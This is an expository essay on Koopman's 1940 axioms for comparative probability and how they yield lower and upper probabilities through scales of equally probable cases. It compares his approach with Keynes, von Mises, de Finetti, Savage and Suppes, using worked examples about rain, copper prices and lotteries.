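# Koopman's axioms for comparative probability and the upper and lower probabilities they yield

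## Judging one thing more probable than another without numbers

Comparative probability is a relation that holds between two propositions when one is no more probable than the other. It involves no numbers. People make such comparisons constantly. On a mild, wet evening, someone can be quite sure that rain tomorrow is more probable than snow without having any view on whether the probability of rain is 0.6 or 0.7. The same person may be unable to say whether rain tomorrow is more probable than a rise in the price of copper that day.

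The usual mathematical theory of probability assumes that any two propositions can be compared, because it gives each one a number between 0 and 1, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. In 1940 the American mathematician B. O. Koopman published a theory that starts from the comparisons and does not assume that a person can make all of them. With his axioms and a supply of equally probable cases, the comparisons generally yield two numbers for each proposition, a lower and an upper value.

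### Ties and gaps

The only basic relation is "no more probable than", and the other comparisons follow from it. Snow is less probable than rain if snow is no more probable than rain and the reverse fails. Two propositions are equally probable if the relation holds in both directions, and incomparable if it holds in neither. An ordering is complete when no two propositions are incomparable.

How probable a person judges rain to be also depends on what that person takes as given, such as whether the barometer is falling or rising. The notation a/h stands for proposition a judged on the supposition that h is true. Koopman's relation compares two such pairs, and a/h ≾ b/k means "a on h is no more probable than b on k". The suppositions can differ, so one can compare rain given a falling barometer with frost given a clear night. In ordinary speech, people leave h out when it is just what they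 already know.

In the copper case, neither side seems more probable, but it doesn't follow that the two are equally probable. A small improvement to one side shows the difference. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets, and consider the proposition "it will rain tomorrow, or ticket 417 will win". This is slightly more probable than rain alone, since it has one more way of coming true. If rain and the copper rise were equally probable, the copper rise would also have to be less probable than rain-or-ticket. But a person who had no idea how to rank rain against copper is unlikely to find that adding one lottery ticket settles the matter. If it doesn't, that person did not judge the two equally probable in the first place.

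This is coherent. *Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* (Ding, Holliday and Icard, 2021) uses a definition on which one event is at least as likely as another when every probability function in some set gives it at least as high a probability. Suppose two advisers both put rain at 0.6, but one puts the copper rise at 0.5 and the other at 0.7, and their client accepts only the comparisons on which they agree. Rain and copper are then incomparable. If the lottery is independent of the weather, adding the ticket raises the probability from 0.6 for rain to 0.6004 for rain-or-ticket for both advisers. The client can now say that rain-or-ticket is more probable than rain, but still can't rank it against copper.

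Some rain in London next year is clearly more probable than a doubling of the copper price by tomorrow lunchtime, so a change of subject does not always prevent comparison. Comparison can also fail within a single subject, as the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes imagined someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high, which is evidence against rain, but the clouds are black, which is evidence for it. In a passage that Ding and colleagues reproduce, Keynes held that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not, and that it becomes "an arbitrary matter to decide for or against the umbrella". For Keynes, the walker's choice to take the umbrella or leave it need not reflect any ranking of rain against no rain.

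Keynes generalised this in a diagram, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints in the *Historical appendix* to its entry on imprecise probabilities. A straight line runs from impossibility to certainty, and a probability with a numerical value, marked A, lies on it. Other paths curve between the same two points. Of two probabilities on the same path, the one nearer certainty is greater, even if no number measures the distance between them. Two probabilities that no path connects have no order. Keynes thought probabilities have numerical values only in "a very special type of case".

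### Koopman's intuitive thesis

Koopman came to comparative probability from mathematics rather than philosophy. Born in Paris in 1900, he moved to the United States in 1915, took a doctorate at Harvard under George David Birkhoff and taught at Columbia. By 1940 he was known for his work on the mathematics of dynamical systems, some of it with John von Neumann. During the Second World War he helped the US Navy work out how to search for submarines.

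Koopman set out his theory of probability in three papers. *The Axioms and Algebra of Intuitive Probability* (Koopman, 1940), published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, gives the formal system. A shorter companion, *The Bases of Probability*, appeared the same year in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. The society's *Official Communications* (1940) announced an invited lecture by Koopman with the same title, to be given in New York on 24 February. *Intuitive Probabilities and Sequences* (Koopman, 1941) covers the connection with long-run frequencies. In *The Axioms of Subjective Probability*, a survey of the field, Fishburn (1986) counts Koopman among its pioneers, with Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

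"Intuitive" in the first title refers to Koopman's view that judgements of comparative probability come from intuition. He held that they come before any data about frequencies, because someone with no sense of one thing's being more probable than another could not make sense of the data. On this view, the axioms only determine which combinations of comparisons are acceptable. For example, if someone judges that snow is no more probable than rain, and that rain is no more probable than an overcast sky, the axioms require them to judge that snow is no more probable than an overcast sky, but they do not supply the judgement about snow and rain.

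Deductive logic is in much the same position. We can use it to show that a conclusion follows from some premises or that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not to learn whether it is raining, and we don't consider this a flaw in logic. In a passage from the *Bulletin* paper that Fine (1973) quotes in the chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Koopman denied that the authority of the starting judgements comes from any general law of probability, logic or experimental science, and suggested that it might be "as much of the aesthetic as of the logical order".

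Fine points out that Koopman thought it impossible to prescribe which comparisons people should make, and was content with axioms that infinitely many sets of comparisons would satisfy. Two people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether rain is more probable than snow while both obey every axiom, and the theory provides no way to tell which of them has judged the evidence better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted more, and at first looked for a single correct number for how strongly any piece of evidence supports any hypothesis. Koopman's aim was more modest, which also makes his position harder to refute.

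Koopman and Keynes agree that some probabilities cannot be compared, but they differ over what a probability judgement is about. Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between propositions that exists whether or not anyone perceives it, so a gap in the ordering is a fact about the evidence and the conclusion. In Koopman's system, as Fine describes it, an individual sets the ordering by intuition, subject to the axioms. A gap may then mean only that this person has made no judgement, and more thought might close it. Koopman also stated exact axioms and proved what numbers they yield, which Keynes had only sketched.

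### Von Mises and the frequency theory

Richard von Mises criticized the thesis within months. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, an address to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics on 11 September 1940, he quoted a claim from a paper published that year in a mathematical journal that probability "derives directly from intuition and is prior to objective experience". He called this scholastic. He also objected to the author's description of probability as a metaphysical problem, because he thought the calculus of probability had no more to do with metaphysics than geometry or mechanics. Von Mises did not name the author, but the year, the kind of journal and above all the thesis make it very likely that he was quoting Koopman's *Annals* paper.

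Von Mises had been working since 1919 on a very different theory, about what he called mass phenomena, such as games of chance or the share of healthy forty-year-old men who live to be forty-one. The theory represents such a phenomenon by an infinite sequence of results, a *kollektiv*, that must meet two conditions. First, the relative frequency of each result must tend to a limit. Second, that limit must stay the same if one keeps only some of the results, chosen by a rule that may use earlier results but not the one in question. This second condition expresses mathematically the fact that gambling systems don't work. The probability of a result is its limiting frequency in the sequence, so a single event taken by itself has no probability.

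Von Mises declined to apply the mathematics of probability to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. He granted that people use the word "probable" for such questions, but they also use "energy" in ways unrelated to physics, and this does physics no harm.

This argument defends the frequency theory well but is weaker as an attack on Koopman. The comparison with energy shows that a science may define its terms narrowly, but not that the judgements left outside the definition have no rules, and Koopman was offering rules for exactly those judgements. Rain tomorrow is a better test case than Napoleon, since Koopman's theory concerns what he called experimental propositions, meaning statements that an experiment could show to be true or false. Rain tomorrow is a single event, anyone can check it by waiting a day, and people have to act on it.

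Tomorrow belongs to many sequences of similar days, and the frequency of rain among all October days differs from the frequency among October days that follow a falling barometer. Von Mises accepted that one event may therefore have different probabilities in different sequences. Someone deciding about a picnic still has to choose a sequence, and the frequencies do not determine which one. Koopman's notation at least has a place for this choice, because the h in a/h is the information the judge relies on.

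Koopman's own view supplies a deeper reply to von Mises, though he did not frame it as one. Fine reports that Koopman was well aware that nobody can reach a conclusion about probability without a premise about probability. Von Mises's account of his own theory supports this. He said that every problem in probability is to calculate the limiting frequencies in derived sequences from given limiting frequencies in the original ones. Suppose a player wins single games with limiting frequency p, and the games are grouped into sets of three, each won by whoever wins the most games. The player then wins sets with limiting frequency $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$. For p = 0.6 this is 0.648, a figure only as reliable as the 0.6 used to calculate it.

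Von Mises would base the 0.6 on the record of games. But a finite record is compatible with any limit. A million games with 600,000 wins could be the start of a sequence whose limit is 0.2. Von Mises answered the complaint about infinite sequences by comparing them to the infinite straight lines used in geometry, although every real line is finite. That is a fair defence of idealising, but someone must still judge that the idealised sequence with limit 0.6 suits this player better than the one with limit 0.2. On Koopman's thesis, that judgement is already a judgement of probability.

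### What the 1941 theorem assumes

Koopman wanted to keep probability connected to frequencies, and his 1941 paper includes a theorem that relates the two. It concerns an infinite series of trials, each a success or a failure, and some evidence E about the series. Fine sets out two conditions. The first is that the trials are symmetric given E: for any number n, at least one success among any n trials is exactly as probable as at least one success among any other n. (De Finetti had studied the same kind of symmetry under the name of exchangeability.) The second is that the relative frequency of success has a limit p, and that E includes the value of p. Under these conditions, the probability of success on any particular trial, given E, is p.

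Suppose a machine produces an endless run of bolts. If, according to E, the long-run share of defective bolts is 3 per cent, and nothing in E distinguishes any bolt or group of bolts from the rest, then the probability on E that the fifty-eighth bolt is defective is 0.03. This assigns a probability to a single event, which von Mises refused to allow, and the number equals the one his theory gives for the whole sequence.

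These are very strong assumptions. No inspector has ever had evidence that gives the limit of an infinite sequence, so the theorem cannot be used to turn an inspection record into a probability. Fine treats it as a check on Koopman's definition of numerical probability, and remarks that any other result would have been surprising under such stringent conditions. The first condition is itself a statement of comparative probability. Someone has to judge that the fifty-eighth bolt is no more likely to be defective than the fifty-ninth before they can learn anything about either from the frequency. The theorem is therefore consistent with Koopman's own rule that a conclusion about probability requires a premise about probability.

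With the bolts, the evidence included an exact number. We have nothing comparable for tomorrow's rain, let alone for copper, and demanding an exact number there starts to look odd. In *The Measurement of Belief* (1974), the philosopher Patrick Suppes observed that almost everyone who has thought about measuring belief admits to some unease at always being asked for the next decimal. One response is that the decimals exist but are hard to get at. On this picture, a person's mind contains a black box that holds an exact probability for everything but outputs only comparisons. Someone who can't rank rain against copper would then have a ranking but be unable to read it. The picture is usually attributed to the statistician I. J. Good, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he meant it literally. Another response is that the comparisons, gaps included, are all there is. Whether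 there are always numbers behind the comparisons depends on how much the axioms let us derive from comparisons alone.

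## Koopman's axioms and how they produce two numbers

Koopman's system has nine axioms about the relation ≾ and one separate assumption that equally probable cases exist in any number we choose. In the symbols below, ab means "a and b", and no supposition contradicts itself.

### The nine axioms

Two axioms connect probability with logic.

1. If k implies b, then a/h ≾ b/k.
2. If h implies a, and a/h ≾ b/k, then k implies b.

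Under the first axiom, nothing is more probable than a certainty. For example, rain tomorrow is no more probable than a die showing a number that is either even or odd, given that the die lands on one of its faces.

Axiom 2 says that only a certainty is as probable as a certainty. Probability theory does not usually assume this, as Fine points out in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The usual theory gives "at least one tail" a probability of 1, because the probability of n heads in a row, $1/2^n$, falls below every positive number as n grows. But an endless run of heads is logically possible, so by axiom 2 "at least one tail" is less probable than a certainty.

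The next two make ≾ an ordering.

3. a/h ≾ a/h.
4. If a/h ≾ b/k and b/k ≾ c/l, then a/h ≾ c/l.

Koopman's axioms include reflexivity and transitivity. Because of transitivity, we can sometimes compare two propositions indirectly by comparing each with a lottery. If a strike at a copper mine is no more probable than winning a lottery with 100 of its 1,000 tickets, and that win is no more probable than rain, then the strike is no more probable than rain.

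The fifth axiom reverses a comparison under negation.

5. If a/h ≾ b/k, then not-b/k ≾ not-a/h.

If snow tomorrow is no more probable than rain, then a day without rain is no more probable than a day without snow.

In the usual theory, the probability that a and c are both true is the probability of a times the probability of c given a. The axioms of composition and decomposition express this product rule without numbers, and they apply when ac is possible on h and bd is possible on k.

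6. If a/h ≾ b/k and c/ah ≾ d/bk, then ac/h ≾ bd/k. The same conclusion follows if a/h ≾ d/bk and c/ah ≾ b/k.
7. If ac/h ≾ bd/k and b/k ≾ a/h, then c/ah ≾ d/bk. More generally, if either of a/h and c/ah is at least as probable as either of b/k and d/bk, the remaining one of the first two is no more probable than the remaining one of the others.

Suppose a strike is no more probable than a frost, and a price rise given a strike is no more probable than a burst pipe given a frost. Composition then implies that a strike with a price rise is no more probable than a frost with a burst pipe. Decomposition infers a conditional comparison from a joint one. If a strike with a price rise is no more probable than a frost with a burst pipe, but a strike is at least as probable as a frost, then a price rise given a strike is no more probable than a burst pipe given a frost.

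The last two axioms are alternative presumption and subdivision.

8. If a/ch ≾ b/k and a/(not-c)h ≾ b/k, then a/h ≾ b/k.
9. Let a be the statement that one of $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is true, where no two of them can be true together, and let b be the same kind of statement about $b_1, \dots, b_n$. If $a_1/a$ ≾ … ≾ $a_n/a$ and $b_1/b$ ≾ … ≾ $b_n/b$, then $a_1/a$ ≾ $b_n/b$.

The axiom of alternative presumption implies that if rain is no more probable than heads given that the barometer falls, and no more probable than heads given that it doesn't, then rain is no more probable than heads for someone who hasn't looked at the barometer. The axiom of subdivision implies that if two races each have six runners and a winner, the weakest runner in one race is no more likely to win than the favourite in the other. This would follow from arithmetic if the probabilities were numbers, since the smallest of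 six probabilities that add up to 1 is at most one sixth and the largest is at least one sixth.

Fine leaves these two axioms out because they become theorems if the ordering is complete. In the proof of alternative presumption, the conclusion follows by transitivity if a/h ≾ a/ch or a/h ≾ a/(not-c)h. Otherwise, since the ordering is complete, a/h is more probable than both. We can reach ac from h in two ways, by adding a and then c, or c and then a. Since a/h is more probable than a/ch, decomposition makes c/ah no more probable than c/h. In the same way, not-c/ah is no more probable than not-c/h. By the negation axiom, c/ah and c/h are then equally probable, and a second use of decomposition gives a/h ≾ a/ch, which contradicts a/h being more probable than a/ch. (Cases in which some of the conjunctions are impossible need separate treatment.) Someone who can't compare a/h with a/ch can't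 use this argument, so a theory that allows incomparable probabilities has to assume the principle.

Subdivision is probably the hardest of the nine axioms to accept on sight. In the blog post *Missed Article* (2020), Mc Kiernan reports that the philosopher James Hawthorne keeps most of the axioms essentially unchanged but sets Subdivision aside, noting that it may not seem as intuitively compelling as the others. Mc Kiernan derives Subdivision from a simpler and more general principle, together with an axiom equivalent to two in Koopman's later revision.

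Apart from reflexivity and the comparisons with certainties, the axioms only let us infer new comparisons from ones already made. So if two advisers both obey the axioms, and a client accepts exactly the comparisons they agree on, the client obeys the axioms too.

### Addition and strict comparison

The axioms on products and negation imply a rule for adding probabilities. Suppose a and b exclude each other on h, c and d exclude each other on k, and a/h ≾ c/k and b/h ≾ d/k. Then "a or b" on h is no more probable than "c or d" on k. The proof has four steps, apart from boundary cases.

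- By negation, not-c/k ≾ not-a/h.
- Since b excludes a, we can treat b as "not-a, and then b", and d as "not-c, and then d". We know that b/h ≾ d/k, although the first stage on the left is at least as probable as the first stage on the right. By decomposition, b/(not-a)h ≾ d/(not-c)k.
- Negating this and applying composition, we find that "neither c nor d" on k is no more probable than "neither a nor b" on h.
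- Negating once more gives the result.

Decomposition and axiom 2 also show that if a implies b on h, but b does not imply a, then a/h is strictly less probable than b/h. Suppose instead that b/h ≾ a/h. We can treat b as "b, and then a certainty" and, since a implies b on h, treat a as "b, and then a". The first stages are the same, so by decomposition the certainty is no more probable than a/bh. By axiom 2, b would then imply a on h, which contradicts our assumption.

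This result assumes a judge who knows all the logical relations. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, describes someone who has just learned that Y entails X but doesn't know whether X also entails Y. This person judges X at least as likely as Y and makes no judgement about whether it is strictly more likely. That seems sensible, but Koopman's axioms rule it out. They require X and Y to be equally probable if X also entails Y, and Y to be less probable if it doesn't.

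### Scales of equally probable cases

An n-scale is a set of n mutually exclusive propositions, not all of them contradictory, that someone judges equally probable assuming that one of them is true. A lottery with a thousand tickets gives a 1,000-scale if the person sees no reason to favour any ticket. The scale need not be related to the proposition whose probability we want to measure.

The separate assumption is that an n-scale exists for every whole number n. A real lottery has a limited number of tickets, but coin tosses can provide scales as large as we like. Someone who considers the coin fair and the tosses independent will judge the $2^k$ possible sequences of k tosses equally probable. Fine recognises the assumption as a stronger form of one Savage made about partitions. Koopman left the choice of scales, like the comparisons themselves, to the user's intuition.

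Scales can measure anything only if they agree, and the subdivision axiom ensures that they do. Given a fair die and six shuffled cards, it makes any one face no more probable than any one card, and vice versa, so the two are equally probable. Without the axiom, a person could judge all the faces equally probable and all the cards equally probable, yet be unable to compare a face with a card.

By the addition rule, any three faces are then as probable as any three cards. The rule also lets us compare scales of different sizes. If we sort the tickets of a 1,000-scale into 100 groups of ten, the groups are equally probable and form a 100-scale, so 350 tickets in a thousand are as probable as 35 in a hundred. Because each ticket might win, adding a ticket to a group makes it strictly more probable that the group wins.

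### The lower and upper limits

We measure a/h by comparing it with the proposition that one of k cases from an n-scale is true, for each k from 0 to n. Let t(n) be the largest k for which a/h is at least as probable as this proposition, and let T(n) be the smallest k for which a/h is no more probable than it. Both numbers exist because a/h is at least as probable as a contradiction (k = 0) and no more probable than a certainty (k = n).

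The lower probability of a/h is the limit of t(n)/n as n grows, and the upper probability is the limit of T(n)/n. It isn't obvious that there are such limits, since t(n)/n might have kept jumping about from one scale to the next. The following inequality, which holds for any two scale sizes m and n, rules this out:

$$\frac{t(m)}{m} \le \frac{t(n)+1}{n}$$

Suppose n·t(m) were greater than m(t(n)+1). We know that a/h is at least as probable as t(m) cases out of m, which is the same as n·t(m) cases out of mn. It would then be at least as probable as m(t(n)+1) cases out of mn, which is the same as t(n)+1 cases out of n. This contradicts the definition of t(n) as the largest number of cases out of n for which this holds.

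No scale can therefore yield a fraction above (t(n)+1)/n. Let L be the smallest number that none of the fractions t(m)/m exceeds. Then L lies between t(n)/n and (t(n)+1)/n. These bounds are 1/n apart, so t(n)/n approaches L as n grows. The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed puts the upper probability between (T(n)−1)/n and T(n)/n.

Suppose a is a rise in the price of copper tomorrow, and h is everything that some person knows today. The person compares the rise with a lottery of ten tickets, and judges it at least as probable as a win for one of three given tickets and no more probable than a win for one of seven. For four, five or six tickets, the person can't say which is more probable. Larger lotteries give the following results.

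| n | t(n) | T(n) | Lower probability is between | Upper probability is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 100 | 35 | 62 | 0.35 and 0.36 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 354 | 617 | 0.354 and 0.355 | 0.616 and 0.617 |

The limits are near 0.354 and 0.617. Finer scales locate each limit more exactly but do not make them equal. The thousand-ticket lottery already shows that they differ by at least 0.616 − 0.355 = 0.261, because the person can't compare the copper rise with any number of tickets from 355 to 616.

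A complete ordering would leave no such gap. Since the rise is not at least as probable as t(n)+1 cases, it would have to be no more probable than those cases. T(n) would then exceed t(n) by at most 1, and the two limits would be equal. Koopman called a pair a/h appraisable when its two limits are equal. A pair can be appraisable even if some comparisons with a scale fail. For example, someone might rank a proposition above any quantity of tickets less than half and below any quantity more than half, but be unable to compare it with exactly half. Its lower and upper probabilities would still both be 0.5.

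### Negation, sums and products

By the negation axiom, a/h is at least as probable as t cases out of n exactly when not-a/h is no more probable than the other n − t. The upper probability of not-a is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of a, and its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of a. For "no copper rise tomorrow" this gives an interval of about 0.383 to 0.646, as wide as the interval for the rise. If a/h is appraisable, so is not-a/h, and their probabilities add to 1.

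Suppose a and b are mutually exclusive. If a is at least as probable as s cases of a scale, and b as t cases of the same scale, then by the addition rule "a or b" is at least as probable as s + t cases. The lower probability of "a or b" is therefore at least the sum of the two lower probabilities, and its upper probability is at most the sum of the two upper ones. The sum can fall short of the lower probability of "a or b". For example, the lower probabilities of a copper rise and of no copper rise add up to 0.737, although one or the other is certain. If a/h and b/h are both appraisable, "a or b" is appraisable too, and its probability is exactly the sum.

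Products work in a similar way. Suppose rain is at least as probable as five tickets in ten, and a gale given rain is at least as probable as two tickets in ten. In a lottery with 100 tickets, a win for one of a chosen 50 is as probable as five in ten, and given such a win, a win for one of a chosen 10 among those 50 is as probable as two in ten. By composition, rain with a gale is at least as probable as 10 tickets in 100. In general, the lower probability of ab/h is at least the lower probability of a/h times that of b/ah, and the upper probability of ab/h is at most the upper probability of a/h times that of b/ah. If a/h and b/ah are both appraisable, so is ab/h, and the ordinary product rule holds.

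For appraisable pairs, which have only one possible value, composition secures the product rule. Fine seems to contradict this by saying that the assumption about scales guarantees only a probability function that never reverses the ordering, and that it does not follow that this function obeys the product rule. That is right if we consider the scales without the other axioms, since composition is needed to connect what is probable on h with what is probable on ah. The remark also covers pairs that are not appraisable, and for these we can choose values that break the rule. Suppose rain has the interval 0.4 to 0.6, a gale given rain has the same interval, and the two together have 0.16 to 0.36. Someone could pick 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which are all inside their intervals, but the product rule requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the two together.

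Two events can each be appraisable when a combination of them is not. Suppose a client's two advisers each give rain and a gale a probability of 0.5, but one gives the two occurring together a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.4. Rain is then appraisable for the client, and so is a gale. But "rain or a gale" has a probability of 0.9 for the first adviser and 0.6 for the second, so for the client it has an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 and is not appraisable.

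### What the intervals lose

If the upper probability of one pair is below the lower probability of another, the first pair is less probable. This follows by transitivity, because a fine enough scale has some number of cases that falls between the two. If a/h ≾ b/k, neither the lower nor the upper probability of a/h exceeds that of b/k. When the intervals overlap, though, they don't show whether the two pairs are comparable.

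A person may be unable to compare two propositions. Konek's example, written before 2025, is that copper will cost more than £2 a pound in 2025 (A) and that nickel will cost more than £3 (C). Suppose one of a client's two advisers gives A a probability of 0.3 and C 0.6, while the other gives A 0.6 and C 0.3. If the client accepts only what the advisers agree on, A and C both have the interval 0.3 to 0.6, and they are incomparable.

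Let B be "A is true, or ticket 417 will win", in a thousand-ticket lottery unrelated to metal prices. The first adviser puts B at 0.3007 and the second at 0.6004, so B has almost the same interval as A and C. But A implies B, and both advisers find B more probable than A. From the intervals alone, the client could not tell that B is comparable with A but C is not.

The information is lost because an interval doesn't record which adviser gave which value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* entry compares a set of probability functions to a committee and calls lower and upper values "summary functions". The entry doesn't treat even the full set of values that the members give a proposition as an adequate representation of belief in it. A and C illustrate the problem, since each has only the values 0.3 and 0.6.

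One remedy is to bound the difference between two propositions instead of bounding each separately. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, describes a test that does this by treating a proposition as a quantity equal to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A list of comparisons implies that A is no more probable than B exactly when the lower bound on the expected value of B − A is not negative. With the two advisers, the expected value of B − A is between 0.0004 and 0.0007, so A is no more probable than B. The expected value of C − A is between −0.3 and 0.3, so neither comparison between A and C follows.

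Even the bounds on a difference can fail to show that one event is more probable than another. If ticket 417 in B is replaced with an endless run of heads, no scale is fine enough to measure the addition, so A and B have the same interval, from 0.3 to 0.6, and both bounds on B − A are zero. Regoli's test would count A and B as equally probable, although B is still more probable than A by Koopman's second axiom.

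## How Koopman's result compares with other representation theorems

A representation theorem is a proof that numbers of some kind can represent any comparisons that obey certain axioms. Most such theorems about probability assume a complete ordering and are meant to yield a single probability function. The function fully agrees with the ordering if a is no more probable than b exactly when a's number is no larger than b's. It almost agrees if it never reverses the ordering but may give two propositions the same number when one is more probable. Even when every pair is appraisable, Koopman's numbers may only almost agree, since an endless run of heads gets 0, the same as a contradiction.

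### De Finetti's conjecture

De Finetti's axioms compare propositions without suppositions. Konek lists five.

1. A contradiction is less probable than a certainty.
2. Nothing is less probable than a contradiction.
3. The relation is transitive.
4. The ordering is complete.
5. If c excludes both a and b, then a is no more probable than b exactly when "a or c" is no more probable than "b or c".

Koopman's axioms imply all of these except the fourth.

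Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, describes how de Finetti came to think that five such axioms might be enough to guarantee a fully agreeing probability function when there are finitely many possibilities. De Finetti's early work derived exact numbers by comparing propositions with an unlimited supply of equally likely auxiliary propositions, much as Koopman did with his scales. In 1949 the mathematician George Pólya argued that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. De Finetti replied with a theory that had no auxiliary propositions, and conjectured that the axioms alone were enough in the finite case.

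Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an ordering built on five possibilities. We can construct a similar one from a race that exactly one of five runners will win. Suppose someone gives runners a, b, c, d and e chances of 5, 14, 18, 24 and 39 per cent, and orders all 32 propositions about the winner by probability. This ordering obeys the axioms because it comes from probabilities. The probability of "b or e" is 53 per cent, that of "a, c or d" is 47 per cent, and no other proposition has a probability between these two.

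Now reverse those two and leave everything else alone. The ordering is still transitive, because the two were neighbours. It still obeys the fifth axiom, which only connects comparisons that differ by a case added to both sides. These two propositions have no runner in common, so there is nothing to remove, and together they cover all the runners, so there is nothing to add. The new ordering contains the four comparisons that Snow reports from the 1959 example:

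| More probable | Less probable | Original chances (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | 24 and 23 |
| b or c | a or d | 32 and 29 |
| a or e | c or d | 44 and 42 |
| a, c or d | b or e | 47 and 53 |

Runners a, c and d each appear twice in each column, while b and e appear once in each. No probability function p can fully agree with the ordering, because adding the four inequalities would then make 2p(a) + p(b) + 2p(c) + 2p(d) + p(e) greater than itself. The chances 1/16, 2/16, 3/16, 4/16 and 6/16 almost agree with the ordering, but they turn all four comparisons into ties.

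### Cancellation and fine partitions

The logician Dana Scott gave the best-known repair in 1964, building on a condition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had found. Scott's cancellation condition applies to two lists of propositions, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and $B_1, \dots, B_n$, that contain the same number of true propositions however things turn out. If each of $A_1, \dots, A_{n-1}$ is at least as probable as its counterpart in the other list, then $B_n$ must be at least as probable as $A_n$. In the race, given the first three rows of the table, the condition requires "b or e" to be at least as probable as "a, c or d". For a complete ordering of finitely many possibilities, this condition and de Finetti's first two axioms are necessary and sufficient for full agreement.

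Snow offers a reason to accept the condition. Suppose that for each row of the table, someone can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if the first proposition is true and one that pays $1 if the second is true. A person with the faulty ordering picks the first ticket in each row and expects to do better with those four tickets than with the other four, even though both sets pay $2 if a, c or d wins and $1 if b or e wins.

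The condition is hard to check because the lists can be long. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) proves that for every m ≥ 6, some ordering on m possibilities satisfies the condition of length m − 2 but fails it at length m − 1, so no fixed length is enough for every case. The resulting function is also not unique. In the original race, we could move a tenth of a percentage point from b to e without changing any comparison. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) therefore treats a representable finite ordering as a special kind of set of probability functions, even though the ordering is complete.

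Savage obtained a unique function in a different way, using a partition axiom. The axiom requires that whenever a is less probable than b, the possibilities can be divided into finitely many cells, each so improbable that "a or this cell" is still less probable than b. A coin that someone considers fair for any number of tosses provides such cells. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) describes how the proof then finds the number for a proposition by taking the largest number of cells that are together less probable than the proposition and dividing it by the total number of cells. Koopman's lower count works in almost the same way. Because Savage assumes a complete ordering, a count from above would approach the same limit.

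Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, points out that Savage's axiom is stronger than the assumption of equally probable cases, which Sergei Bernstein made in 1917, before de Finetti and Koopman. With a complete ordering, equally probable cases yield a unique function that may only almost agree, while Savage's function fully agrees. The endless run of heads explains the difference. Koopman's second axiom makes the run more probable than a contradiction, so Savage's axiom would require a finite division into cells that are each less probable than the run. But in any division into N cells, the most probable cell is at least as probable as one ticket in N, which is more probable than the run. Anyone who counts endless runs among the possibilities therefore has to give up either Koopman's second axiom or Savage's axiom.

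### Suppes on what rationality requires

In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes objected that an endless supply of coin tosses is an assumption about a person's surroundings. He called such axioms structure axioms, because they assert that something exists, and contrasted them with axioms of rationality. Someone deciding whether to have major surgery is not irrational for leaving coin tosses out of the decision. Suppes proposed that an axiom of pure rationality should still hold when we discard some of the possibilities. Savage's partition axiom fails this test because it can become false when we discard the coin tosses.

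Koopman's nine axioms pass the test because they only specify which comparisons follow from others. His assumption that n-scales exist fails, but he had already kept it separate from the axioms. The test doesn't help us assess completeness, which also passes because a person who can compare every two propositions can still do so after we discard some. Suppes's second test is whether an axiom follows from the existence of the intended numerical representation. Completeness passes if that representation is a single function but not if it is a set of functions, and the test can't determine which kind a rational person's beliefs should have.

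The statisticians who discussed the paper defended the use of an ideal scale. Dennis Lindley replied that the idea of a point chosen at random in a square was already part of his world, and that he had found this standard useful in managerial problems in medicine. Cedric Smith pointed out that physicists define absolute temperature through ideal heat engines, even though nobody uses one in practice. Suppes answered that physical measurement also needs a theory of approximation, and that it was odd to accept approximation for mass but seek exact values for belief.

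*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* mentions a more modest defence, that a person's ordering need not include a rich supply of cases as long as it could be extended to include one. Even this requirement rules out the faulty ordering of the runners. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, independently of the race, and each of the four possible results corresponds to one row of the table. A first prize is won if the proposition in the first column of that row is true, so after two heads, for example, it is won if d wins the race. A second prize depends on the second column in the same way. Given any result of the tosses, the first prize is more probable. But given any winner of the race, the two prizes are equally probable. If a wins, for instance, the first prize is won on two of the four results and the second prize on the other two.

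This argument uses only composition, addition and the judgement that the tosses are irrelevant to the race. Koopman's system therefore also excludes the faulty ordering, without assuming completeness. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had themselves suggested coins as a repair. Snow doubts that de Finetti would have welcomed this repair, since much of the conjecture's appeal was that it needed no gambling apparatus.

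Suppes's own system needs only a finite scale. It keeps de Finetti's axioms for all events and adds a finite family of standard events, such as the possible results of a fixed number of fair coin tosses. If one standard event is at least as probable as another, some standard event can be added to the second to make the two equally probable. It follows that the n smallest standard events are equally probable, so each has probability 1/n. An event exactly as probable as some standard event has the same probability, and any other event has two neighbouring values on the scale as its lower and upper probabilities. For example, three tosses have eight possible results. If rain is more probable than any five of them together but less probable than any six, its lower probability is 0.625 and its upper probability is 0.75.

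No interval is wider than 1/n, and asking for another decimal place makes no sense within the system. Suppes admitted that he had partly criticised the standard events, but he thought a fixed n more realistic than an unlimited one.

Suppes's intervals resemble Koopman's but arise for a different reason. Suppes's ordering is complete, so the person can compare rain with every standard event, and the interval is wide only because the scale is coarse. A thousand-ticket lottery would reduce its width to at most 0.001. Koopman's interval for the copper rise, about 0.354 to 0.617, comes from incomparability, so no lottery, however large, would narrow it.

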